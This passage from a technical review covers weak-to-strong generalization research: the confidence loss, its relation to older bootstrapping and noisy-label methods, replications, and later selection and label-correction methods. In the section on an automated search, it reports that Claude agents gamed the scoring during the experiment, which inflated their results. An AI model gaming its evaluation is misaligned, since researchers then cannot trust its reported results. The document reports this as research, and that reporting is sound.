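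Burns and colleagues tuned the settings on the smaller models and eight of the datasets, and kept GPT-4 and the other datasets for the final test. They still used true labels many times while developing the methods, which would be impossible if no one knew the right answers. A user in that situation would also have to choose the higher α for the largest students without being able to check it.

A simpler alternative to fine-tuning is to put five weakly labeled examples in the prompt. On seven of the tasks, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning for the largest students, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

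### Other methods for chess and reward modelling

The researchers also tried two quite different tasks. In the first, a model had to name the best move in a chess puzzle. In the second, reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. The confidence loss was not the best method for either:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Best method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
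| Language tasks | About 25% at the widest gap | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at small gaps | Models of intermediate size | Higher PGR, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers | About 10–20 points higher |

The chess method uses a chain of models. The smallest labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next. There are two intermediate models before the final student. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to Reed and colleagues' loss. The method suits chess because PGR there was high when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger. In early tests, the method gave only small gains on the language tasks and none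 on reward modelling.

Weak supervision could also do harm in chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower on puzzles than the same model without any fine-tuning. The confidence loss doesn't transfer easily to this task because a chess position has many possible moves, and the balancing step is practical only when there are few classes.

Reward modelling is closer to the problem that motivated the research, so the poor results there matter more. OpenAI reported that the confidence loss did not work on ChatGPT preference data. Training the student first on the text of all the conversations, ignoring which answers people preferred, did help. Some of those answers may have come from people or stronger models, which could have made the task easier. Even when the researchers also used true labels to stop training at the best moment, PGR reached only about 30–40%.

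### Alternatives that helped less

Burns and colleagues tried several other ideas from research on noisy labels, without tuning each one fully:

- **Selecting examples.** They trained only on the 5–20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not once 70–80% were.
- **A robust loss.** Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy.
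- **Regularization.** Stronger weight decay, more dropout and averaging the student's weights over time made no significant difference.
- **Rewarding confidence directly.** They added a term that pushes p away from 0.5, based on either the entropy or the squared distance from 0.5. These terms helped when they trained only a final linear layer, but in full fine-tuning they generally did worse than the confidence loss. The entropy term appears in the paper with the wrong sign, and minimizing it as printed would push p towards 0.5.

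Another variant multiplies the two models' probabilities instead of averaging them. For the third example above, the product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for answer 1 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for answer 0, which rescales to a target of 0.78 for answer 1. The target therefore favours the answer that both models rate as more likely, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. In early tests this loss consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on two language tasks, but it did much worse than the confidence loss, so avoiding odd targets like the 0.175 is evidently not enough to make a loss effective.

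### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. This resembles the decline in earlier experiments on noisy labels, but memorization cannot explain it, since the student had not yet seen any example twice. The student must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carry over to new examples. Even unlimited data would not solve this problem, because a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor, and PGR would be zero.

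On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Using weak labels for validation therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain. Noisy validation labels worked much better in Toner and Storkey's tests. Weak labels presumably do worse because they repeat the systematic mistakes of the training labels. The 15- and 10-point differences are slight overestimates, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly luck.

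The confidence loss reduced this overfitting. When the strong model was much larger than the weak one, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. A user who cannot check any labels therefore loses less by stopping at the wrong time.

A second measurement is how often the student gives the same answer as its supervisor. In an invented example of how this agreement relates to accuracy, the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the ceiling is 90.

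| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer where the supervisor is right (of 70) | 68 | 67 |
| Same answer where the supervisor is wrong (of 30) | 18 | 10 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 86 | 77 |
| Correct answers | 68 + 12 = 80 | 67 + 20 = 87 |
| PGR | 50% | 85% |

A perfect student would agree with this supervisor on 70 questions, so agreement above 70 means the student is copying mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning produced this pattern on all three kinds of task, and agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss significantly reduced agreement on the language tasks, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, as in the last column. With two possible answers, this happens exactly when the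 student copies fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

The agreement figures are weaker evidence about the mechanism than they may seem. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the student is right if it disagrees. There is little to gain on questions where both are already right, so any method that greatly improves a student will reduce copying. The stopping experiment is more informative because it shows that continued training on weak labels harms the student's accuracy less.

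Another experiment suggests that a student fine-tuned on weak labels contains more information about the right answers than it uses in its own answers. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the internal activations of several models, for some of the language tasks. The classifier reached 72% accuracy with activations from the original pretrained model and 78% with activations from a model fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than 78%.

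Even without the confidence loss, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to fit them. Pretrained models may find it hard to imitate the errors of smaller models from limited data. This is encouraging, but it makes the experiment a less reliable guide to human supervision, because future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. Further experiments with artificial errors confirmed that how much a student improves on its supervisor depends heavily on how easily it can predict the supervisor's errors.

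## How closely the confidence loss matches the older bootstrapping loss

The confidence loss has the same formula as hard bootstrapping, but Burns and colleagues changed the values that go into it. They also used it on a pretrained student whose training labels contain another model's mistakes instead of random errors. Most of these changes have precedents in research on noisy labels, but together they change the problem the loss is used to solve.

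### The two formulas

The closest match is the version of hard bootstrapping that Reed and colleagues used for object detection, where each location is a separate yes-or-no question. Let p be the network's probability for "yes". Both losses are the cross-entropy between p and a mixed target:

- Reed and colleagues: β y + (1 − β) r, where r is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise
- Burns and colleagues: (1 − α) w + α h, where h is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise

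Here y is the given label and w is the weak label. The targets are identical if β = 1 − α, every weak label is exactly 0 or 1, and t = 0.5. Arazo and colleagues had already rewritten the older loss with the weight on the network's prediction, so their formula needs only a change of symbols.

### What the paper credits

In an appendix to their paper, the OpenAI researchers rewrite the confidence loss as a "self-bootstrapping loss" and cite Reed et al. and Arazo et al. as related work, so it is too strong to say that OpenAI reinvented bootstrapping.

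The main text, however, relates the loss to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimization. It mentions the 2014 bootstrapping paper only in a short survey of noisy-label research, which lists it with co-teaching and DivideMix as examples of "bootstrapping". The main text of Burns and colleagues' 2024 ICML version gives the same credit. A reader who skips the appendix could easily miss the connection, especially because the main text also uses "bootstrapping" for the chain of models in the chess experiments.

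The comparison with entropy minimization is reasonable but less exact. With a threshold of 0.5, the confidence loss adds −log of the larger of the two probabilities. Like entropy, this term is zero when the prediction is fully confident and largest when the two probabilities are equal. But entropy minimization has little effect on undecided predictions, which the hard target moves the most. At p = 0.55, the entropy term pushes the logit up with a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the hard target. At p = 0.9, the strengths are 0.20 and 0.10.

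The median threshold makes the difference larger. It can pull a prediction of 0.6 down towards 0, as it did for one example in the previous section, whereas an entropy penalty always pushes that prediction up.

### From one target to the other

This table uses the same four examples as the previous section. The first column uses settings like those of the 2014 paper, with labels of 0 or 1, α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Each later column adds one change, and the last column is the confidence loss.

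| Student p | Weak label w | 2014 settings | Soft weak labels | α = 0.75 | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.925 | 0.175 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

**Soft weak labels** make it easier for the student to overrule an unsure supervisor. If the supervisor gives probability w to the student's preferred answer, that answer stays ahead in the target as long as

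α > (0.5 − w) / (1 − w)

For w = 0, this is the usual threshold of 0.5 for lasting disagreement. For w = 0.3, as in the first example, α only has to exceed 0.29.

Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were usually well calibrated, so, for example, about 30% of the answers that the supervisor gave a probability of 0.3 were right. The supervisor therefore provides something like the clean probability that Arazo and colleagues had to estimate from the training losses. This doesn't help with the supervisor's confident mistakes.

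The larger weight moves the first target from 0.44 to 0.825, which now favours the student's answer. Arazo and colleagues also allowed weights above 0.5, but only for examples whose labels looked wrong. The confidence loss uses the same weight for every example, so it preserves every disagreement between the student and its supervisor. That helps only if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor when its own predictions begin to dominate the target.

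The median threshold reverses the third target, changing that example's gradient from −0.325 to 0.425, and leaves the other three examples unchanged. It has the same purpose as the class-prior term that Tanaka and colleagues introduced, but it works differently. The average prediction in this batch is 0.65, so with equal class shares and a weight of one, the class-prior term would push all four logits down slightly, with strengths between 0.06 and 0.16.

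Burns and colleagues do not cite the class-prior term, but they do cite the paper by Arazo and colleagues that combines it with hard bootstrapping. EleutherAI takes the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions, which would also work with smaller batches.

A weight of 0.5 is still enough for lasting disagreement when the threshold is a median. Suppose the student ranks example A in the upper half of the batch and example B in the lower half. If it fits both targets, A stays above B as long as

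w_B − w_A < α / (1 − α)

At α = 0.5 the right side is 1, and two soft labels always differ by less than that. At α = 0.2 the right side is 0.25. The weak labels of the first and third examples differ by 0.4, so those two examples would swap places and the student would end up with its supervisor's ranking.

### An earlier switch to the student's predictions

The two methods also differ in how the weight on the network's predictions changes during training. Reed and colleagues switched from ordinary training to a fixed weight, and suggested that future work might learn how to vary the weight over time. The confidence loss uses a simple version of this idea, increasing α on a schedule that is set by hand rather than learned.

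The schedule is very short by earlier standards. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. In a run of two passes through the data, the student has seen only about a quarter of the examples by that point. Arazo and colleagues trained for 30 passes before bootstrapping, or 105 with mixup.

A pretrained student makes this possible. Burns and colleagues built its output layer from the weights the language model already used to produce the characters "0" and "1", so its predictions could be informative from the start. Their released code instead initializes this layer to zero. The student therefore gives every example a probability of 0.5 before its first update, and its ranking is uninformative until it has learned from the weak labels.

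As in the older method, the switch has to come after the student has learned the task but before it has learned the supervisor's mistakes.

### Which other noisy-label ideas they tried

Besides the robust loss, selection by the supervisor's confidence, rewards for confident predictions and product loss described earlier, Burns and colleagues tried three other ideas:

| Idea | What they tried | Result |
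|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Rewarding the same answer to a question and a rephrased version of it | No improvement |
| Added noise | Making some weak labels wrong at random | Less copying early on, but no gain in the end |
| Limiting changes to the student | Training a final layer first, or allowing only simple (low-rank) updates to each layer | No improvement |

Rewarding confident predictions failed when the classes were very unequal in size or when the researchers left out the balancing step. This suggests that such rewards need a safeguard to keep the model from drifting towards one answer.

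The paper cites co-teaching and DivideMix but reports no experiments with either. It also reports no experiments with per-example weights or with replacing the labels during training.

The selection experiment and co-teaching use different evidence, so the first is not a substitute for the second. Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives "no" a probability of 0.98, and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Selecting by the supervisor's confidence keeps this example. Small-loss selection would probably drop it, because the student's loss on the weak label is about 2.3. Whether small-loss selection would work in practice depends on how quickly the student learns to predict such mistakes. Burns and colleagues thought that existing methods, such as those from semi-supervised learning, might bring substantial gains.

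### Random errors and predictable errors

The same paper shows that the accuracy of the weak labels says little about how well a student will learn from them. In the simplest test, the researchers took the internal features that a mid-sized language model computed for a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisors used only some of the features, and the student had access to all of those and more. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, mistakes included. They compared three kinds of weak labels:

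- **A supervisor's labels.** The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Random errors.** The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **A supervisor's labels with random errors added.** The student recovered to about the accuracy of the supervisor, but not beyond it.

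In the third case, the student learned to ignore the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This also explains why adding noise to the weak labels did not help in the main experiments. The noise made copying harder for a while but left the supervisor's bias in place.

An invented example shows why random errors are so much easier to handle. Suppose 70% of the labels are right. If the errors are random, no rule for new questions can be expected to match more than 70% of the labels, and the correct rule achieves that. If the supervisor gets every long question wrong and every other question right, the correct rule still matches 70%, but a student that learns to give the wrong answer to long questions matches 100%, so ordinary training favours the wrong rule.

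The confidence loss reduces the advantage of the wrong rule but does not remove it. The table gives the lowest average loss for a student that answers every question correctly with the same confidence, and for one that copies the supervisor. The weak labels are 0 or 1, and the calculation assumes that the median splits each batch correctly.

| Student | Ordinary cross-entropy | Confidence loss, α = 0.75 |
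|---|---|---|
| Right answer to every question | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Supervisor's answer to every question | 0 | 0 |

A student that copies its supervisor has zero loss in both cases, because its predictions match the weak labels. The confidence loss can keep a student at the right answers if it starts there, but it doesn't measure whether those answers are better. The outcome depends on which rule the student has learned by the time α becomes large.

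In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels for their language tasks, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. The errors were either random or placed on the longest questions, the shortest, those where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. The results varied widely. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

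Tanaka and colleagues had found something similar with CIFAR-10 labels they derived from another network's features. Test accuracy was lower with these labels than with symmetric noise that made more labels wrong, both before and after they applied their label-correction method.

These results are a problem for methods developed mainly on random noise. A student that can predict its supervisor's mistakes will have a low loss on them, so neither a mixture model nor small-loss selection would flag them. High accuracy at 80% symmetric noise is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a supervisor that makes systematic errors on 30% of questions. Burns and colleagues similarly say of their own field that it is easy to choose errors from which students generalize well, but that random errors are very unlike human ones.

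### When the question gives away the weak label

In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating whether the weak model had labeled the answer as correct, followed by a request for the student's own judgment. The student could match the weak model just by repeating the stated label.

| | Original tasks, PGR | Weak label in the question, PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
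| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Almost all of the improvement over the supervisor disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A likely reason is that the student learned to repeat the stated label during the warm-up, when the weak labels made up most of the target. By the time α was large, the student's predictions already matched the weak labels, so the confidence loss had no disagreements to preserve.

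A future model that could predict human answers well would be in a similar position to a model that sees its supervisor's answer in the question, although no real supervisor writes it there.

### An old loss or a new use for it?

The confidence loss is arguably just the older bootstrapping loss. The formula is the same, and Arazo and colleagues had already combined hard bootstrapping with a warm-up, large weights and a class prior. The setting also has a partial precedent in the person-detection experiment by Reed and colleagues, where bootstrapping greatly improved a network that had already learned to locate objects.

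The argument for using the loss on language tasks is that it has to prevent a different problem there. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the network saw each example up to 300 times and risked memorizing individual errors. With at most two passes over each example in the language tasks, the danger was instead that the network would learn a general rule for reproducing its supervisor's mistakes. Fixed weights failed on CIFAR-10, but this did not imply that they would fail on the language tasks. However, Arazo and colleagues found on Clothing1M that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee success.

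The experiments do not fully separate the effects of the loss from those of the setting. Soft labels can't explain the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same labels, and the median threshold made little difference in most cases. The remaining explanation is the large weight on the student's own predictions, combined with predictions good enough to justify it. Running the same students with α = 0.2 would show how much the weight matters, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

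## Later tests of noisy-label methods on weak supervision

Later researchers tested the confidence loss on open models, all much smaller than GPT-4, and compared it with ways of selecting or correcting the weak labels. The loss usually improved accuracy modestly but lowered it on some datasets. The largest gains came from methods that also used true labels from related tasks, and from methods that AI agents developed with repeated feedback from the test data.

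### A replication with open models

EleutherAI used a small language model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to supervise a larger one, Llama 3 8B. It tested this on 25 datasets, most of them from OpenAI's paper, and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. Llama 3 8B did better than its supervisor on all of the other 21.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of these 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally good, it would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of each difference gave weaker evidence, with p = 0.135 for the average effect (paired t-test) and p = 0.079 for the typical effect (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The confidence loss therefore probably hurt performance more on the five datasets where it lost than it helped on a typical dataset where it won.

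EleutherAI measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, while OpenAI measured accuracy. AUC depends only on how the answers are ranked, but accuracy also depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no". If the confidence loss helps partly by moving predictions to the correct side of that threshold, AUC would not reflect this benefit.

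The team tried several other ideas from noisy-label research, and none helped consistently:

- **An entropy loss.** This version mixes in the student's probabilities instead of its rounded predictions, which makes it soft bootstrapping with weak labels.
- **A confidence window.** The student trains only on examples about which it is still unsure.
- **Relabelling by the student.** The trained student relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trains on the new labels. Tanaka and colleagues also finished by training a new network on corrected labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
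- **Relabelling or filtering with a probe.** A simple classifier learns to predict the weak labels from Llama's internal activations. The team either trained the student on the classifier's predictions or dropped the 10% of examples where it disagreed most with the weak label. Both usually did worse than ordinary training.

One explanation EleutherAI offers is that ordinary training on weak labels already brings out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models. Assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's chart. The confidence loss had little effect in that region either. The replication therefore agrees with OpenAI's results for smaller models but does not test the large gain for GPT-4.

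### Swapping the label and the prediction

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, changed the part of the loss that compares the student with its supervisor. With p as the student's probability for answer 1 and w as the weak label, reverse cross-entropy swaps the two in the ordinary formula:

−p log w − (1 − p) log(1 − w)

Symmetric cross-entropy, which did well on the medical images, adds this term to the ordinary loss, whereas here the term replaces the ordinary loss. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit is p(1 − p) log((1 − w)/w). The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the student's prediction is p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so confident predictions are hard to correct.

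The table applies it to the four examples used earlier for the confidence loss:

| Student p | Weak label w | Cross-entropy gradient | Reverse cross-entropy gradient | Confidence loss gradient, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Reverse cross-entropy is close to the confidence loss on three of the examples. It differs on the third example, where the median threshold pushed the student away from an answer that both models favoured. But when the student and supervisor disagree, reverse cross-entropy only delays the student's switch to the supervisor's answer. In the first example, it keeps pushing the student slowly towards that answer, whereas the confidence loss would let the student settle at 0.825.

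Yao and colleagues trained models to predict which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or less harmful. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, another family of small language models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. With GPT-2, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Reverse KL divergence, a related loss that is lowest when the student matches its supervisor exactly, beat ordinary KL divergence in all 12. With Pythia, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. The researchers suggest that Pythia supervisors make fewer errors, which leaves less to gain. Each student made one pass through 4,000 weakly labelled examples, so slowing its drift towards the supervisor may have been enough to produce the gains.

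They then added a confidence term, based on the student's rounded predictions, to both ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, using GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data. They set the term's weight, α, to only 0.2 because they feared that a larger weight would be unstable with batches of 16. The term helped ordinary cross-entropy slightly, and reverse cross-entropy was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy when both included it. Reed and colleagues used the same weight in their digit experiments and saw a similarly modest benefit, but the GPT-2 students are too small to show what α = 0.2 would do for GPT-4.

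The paper also proves that a student trained with reverse KL divergence will beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The proof assumes that the student can represent the right answers and that averaging the predictions of any two possible students gives another possible student. An ordinary softmax final layer does not meet the averaging condition, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it will work with such a layer. In 2 of the 12 GPT-2 comparisons, students trained with reverse losses did worse than their supervisors.

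### Deciding which weak labels to use

All the losses so far treat the examples alike. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead trained the student to recognize which questions it can already answer. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the student questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and record which ones it gets right.
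2. Train an extra output on the student to predict this. They call its estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.
3. On the new task, use the student's own answer as the label wherever P(IK) is above 0.8.
4. Elsewhere, keep the weak label but smooth it. The new label is 90% the weak label and 10% an average of the labels in the batch, with more weight on similar questions.

In bootstrapping terms, α is 1 for questions the student seems able to answer and 0 for the rest, apart from the slight smoothing. The smoothing can change which answer a label favours only if the weak label is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

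The student was Qwen-14B, with either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as its supervisor. Lang and colleagues also tested the confidence loss and reverse KL divergence, which makes this a useful comparison of all three ideas. The figures are the percentage of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

| Supervisor | Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
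| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 46.0 | 61.0 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 44.6 |

The selective method did best in every row, but it also trained on true labels for the ARC questions, which the other methods did not use. To measure the effect of this extra training alone, the researchers trained a student on the ARC data without using P(IK) to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, PGR rose from 44.8% to 64.4% on SciQ, from 17.6% to 33.1% on BoolQ and from 21.2% to 29.7% on CosmosQA. The extra training therefore accounts for most of the gain on SciQ and BoolQ and about a third of it on CosmosQA. These shares are rough because the supervisor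 and the ceiling are only 10 or 11 points apart in accuracy, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by about ten points.

P(IK) also has to work on tasks without true labels. After training on ARC, it separated known from unknown questions with an AUC of 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, where guessing would score 50%. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, it scored 48%. Lang and colleagues conclude that P(IK) generalizes to other tasks and levels of difficulty, but the maths result suggests it can fail on problems much harder than those it was trained on.

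Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the supervisor's knowledge instead of the student's. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. The network learns this on a dataset with true labels, then scores the weak labels on a different dataset, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. These are average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with the same number of training examples for each method:

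| | OLMo2, 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Trained on random weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Trained on the supervisor's most confident labels | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Trained on the most trusted labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Trained on random true labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Training on labels selected by trust came within 0.3 points of training on true labels, while selecting by the supervisor's confidence hardly helped. With the Qwen supervisor, about 98% of the labels selected by trust were correct.

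The OLMo2 column also shows that PGR can be high before any training. The student's PGR was 81% before training and 83% after training on random weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student's score. By that measure, random weak labels recover 12% of what true labels would add, compared with 96% for trusted labels.

The method works partly because of which examples it selects, not only because their labels are clean. In a chess experiment, the researchers kept the puzzles the trust network had selected but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions. The largest student then solved 43.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when trained on the supervisor's moves and 39.9% when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with official solutions. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered more than the few wrong labels. The trust network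 tended to choose easier puzzles, but matching their difficulty did not reproduce the gain for larger students.

The method's results were weaker elsewhere. On chess, a 13B OLMo2 student reached 41.5%, compared with 54.5% when trained on true labels. Selecting labels made little difference on competition maths, where an 8B student scored 26.0% with random weak labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with true ones. The trust network also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

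### A search by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the Anthropic experiment in which copies of Claude searched for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The two models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's methods had done poorly on this kind of task.

The two human researchers had reached their PGR of 0.23 by tuning four existing approaches, which did not include the confidence loss. Nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit and gamed the scoring in several ways, so the scores on this dataset overstate how well the methods would do on new data.

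One of their methods, EM Posterior, reached 0.78 and is close to the older work on label correction. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then alternates between updating the labels and updating the student:

1. **Ask the pretrained student.** Before any training, the student compares the two answers under several prompts and in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability for each answer.
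2. **Model the supervisor's errors.** For each example, the method estimates how often the supervisor would choose answer A if A were right and if B were right. These rates depend on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two models agree.
3. **Combine the evidence.** Bayes' rule turns the starting probability and the weak label into a new soft label.
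4. **Repeat.** The student trains on the new labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the error rates again and recompute the labels. It does this twice.

Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8, but the supervisor chooses B. The new label depends on how reliable the supervisor seems to be on this example:

| Estimated chance that the supervisor is right | New probability of A |
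|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.63 |
| 55% | 0.77 |

The name refers to expectation–maximization (EM). Unlike Reed and colleagues' fixed mixture, the method models how labels go wrong, although not in a strictly correct way. The student's preference and whether the two models agree together determine the weak label, so the method partly uses the label to predict itself.

It also resembles Tanaka and colleagues' joint label optimization, with these differences:

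| | Joint label optimization | EM Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first corrections | A network trained on the noisy labels | A pretrained model, before fine-tuning |
| New label | The network's prediction | The prediction combined with the weak label |
| Model of the errors | None | Error rates for each example |
| Label updates | After every epoch from 70 to 200 | One before training, then two rounds |

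Unlike joint label optimization, EM Posterior uses the weak label again in every round. But if it estimates that the supervisor is unreliable, the new label is little more than the student's own prediction, so the method depends on that prediction being informative.

Other methods from the search also resemble noisy-label techniques. One reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the data whose weak labels best fit the student's internal features, as when similar examples had the same label. EleutherAI's filters used similar information without success, but they removed only about a tenth of the data in most cases, were tested on different tasks, and did not get hundreds of hours of tuning. Another method from the search reached 0.68 by training first on the half of the labels in which the supervisor was more confident, then on all of them.

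Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, where the student had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings. The best method improved on the human-tuned baselines for both maths and code. The other worked for maths but failed for code, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

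The researchers also applied EM Posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preferences about helpfulness. The best version improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since the model had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. EM Posterior is the method that scored 0.78, so this production result does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

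### Co-teaching and DivideMix on labels from other models

Co-teaching and DivideMix have a new use now that language models label much of the training data for smaller classifiers. Experiments on this data are not always weak-to-strong, because the labeller is often the larger model, but the label errors still come from a model.

Such errors have a pattern. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B label SemEval, a dataset for classifying how two things in a sentence are related. About half the labels were wrong, but the error rate varied much more between classes than with synthetic noise. Three different language models also confused similar pairs of classes. Several models may therefore agree on a wrong label, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

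Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, trained RoBERTa, a much smaller network, on labels from the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-3. Averaged over five datasets of reviews, news and questions, the error rates were:

| | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 itself | 25.0 |
| Co-teaching on its labels | 25.4 |
| DivideMix on its labels | 24.9 |
| LG-CoTrain | 23.3 |

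Co-teaching and DivideMix produced classifiers about as accurate as Phi-3, which is useful if the aim is a cheaper model, but overall they corrected few of Phi-3's errors. On film reviews, DivideMix's error rate was 7.7%, compared with 4.8% for Phi-3.

The researchers' method, LG-CoTrain, keeps every example and weights it based on the probabilities each network has assigned to Phi-3's label over the course of training. As in co-teaching, each network uses the other's weights. LG-CoTrain also used a small number of hand labels, so the weighting does not explain all of its lead. The co-teaching and DivideMix scores do not change with the number of hand labels, which suggests that those methods used none.

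Co-teaching corrected more of the labeller's errors in object detection. Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, used OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a text description, to draw boxes on photographs of traffic. They then trained a smaller and faster detector on these boxes. Standard co-teaching drops whole images with high losses, but one image can contain both good and bad boxes, so their version drops individual boxes. These are average precision scores on three datasets:

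| | KITTI | ACDC (bad weather) | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 itself | 32.3 | 18.8 | 30.8 |
| Detector trained on all its boxes | 31.1 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Co-teaching by image | 39.4 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| Co-teaching by box | 46.6 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| Detector trained on hand labels | 90.3 | 29.6 | 51.9 |

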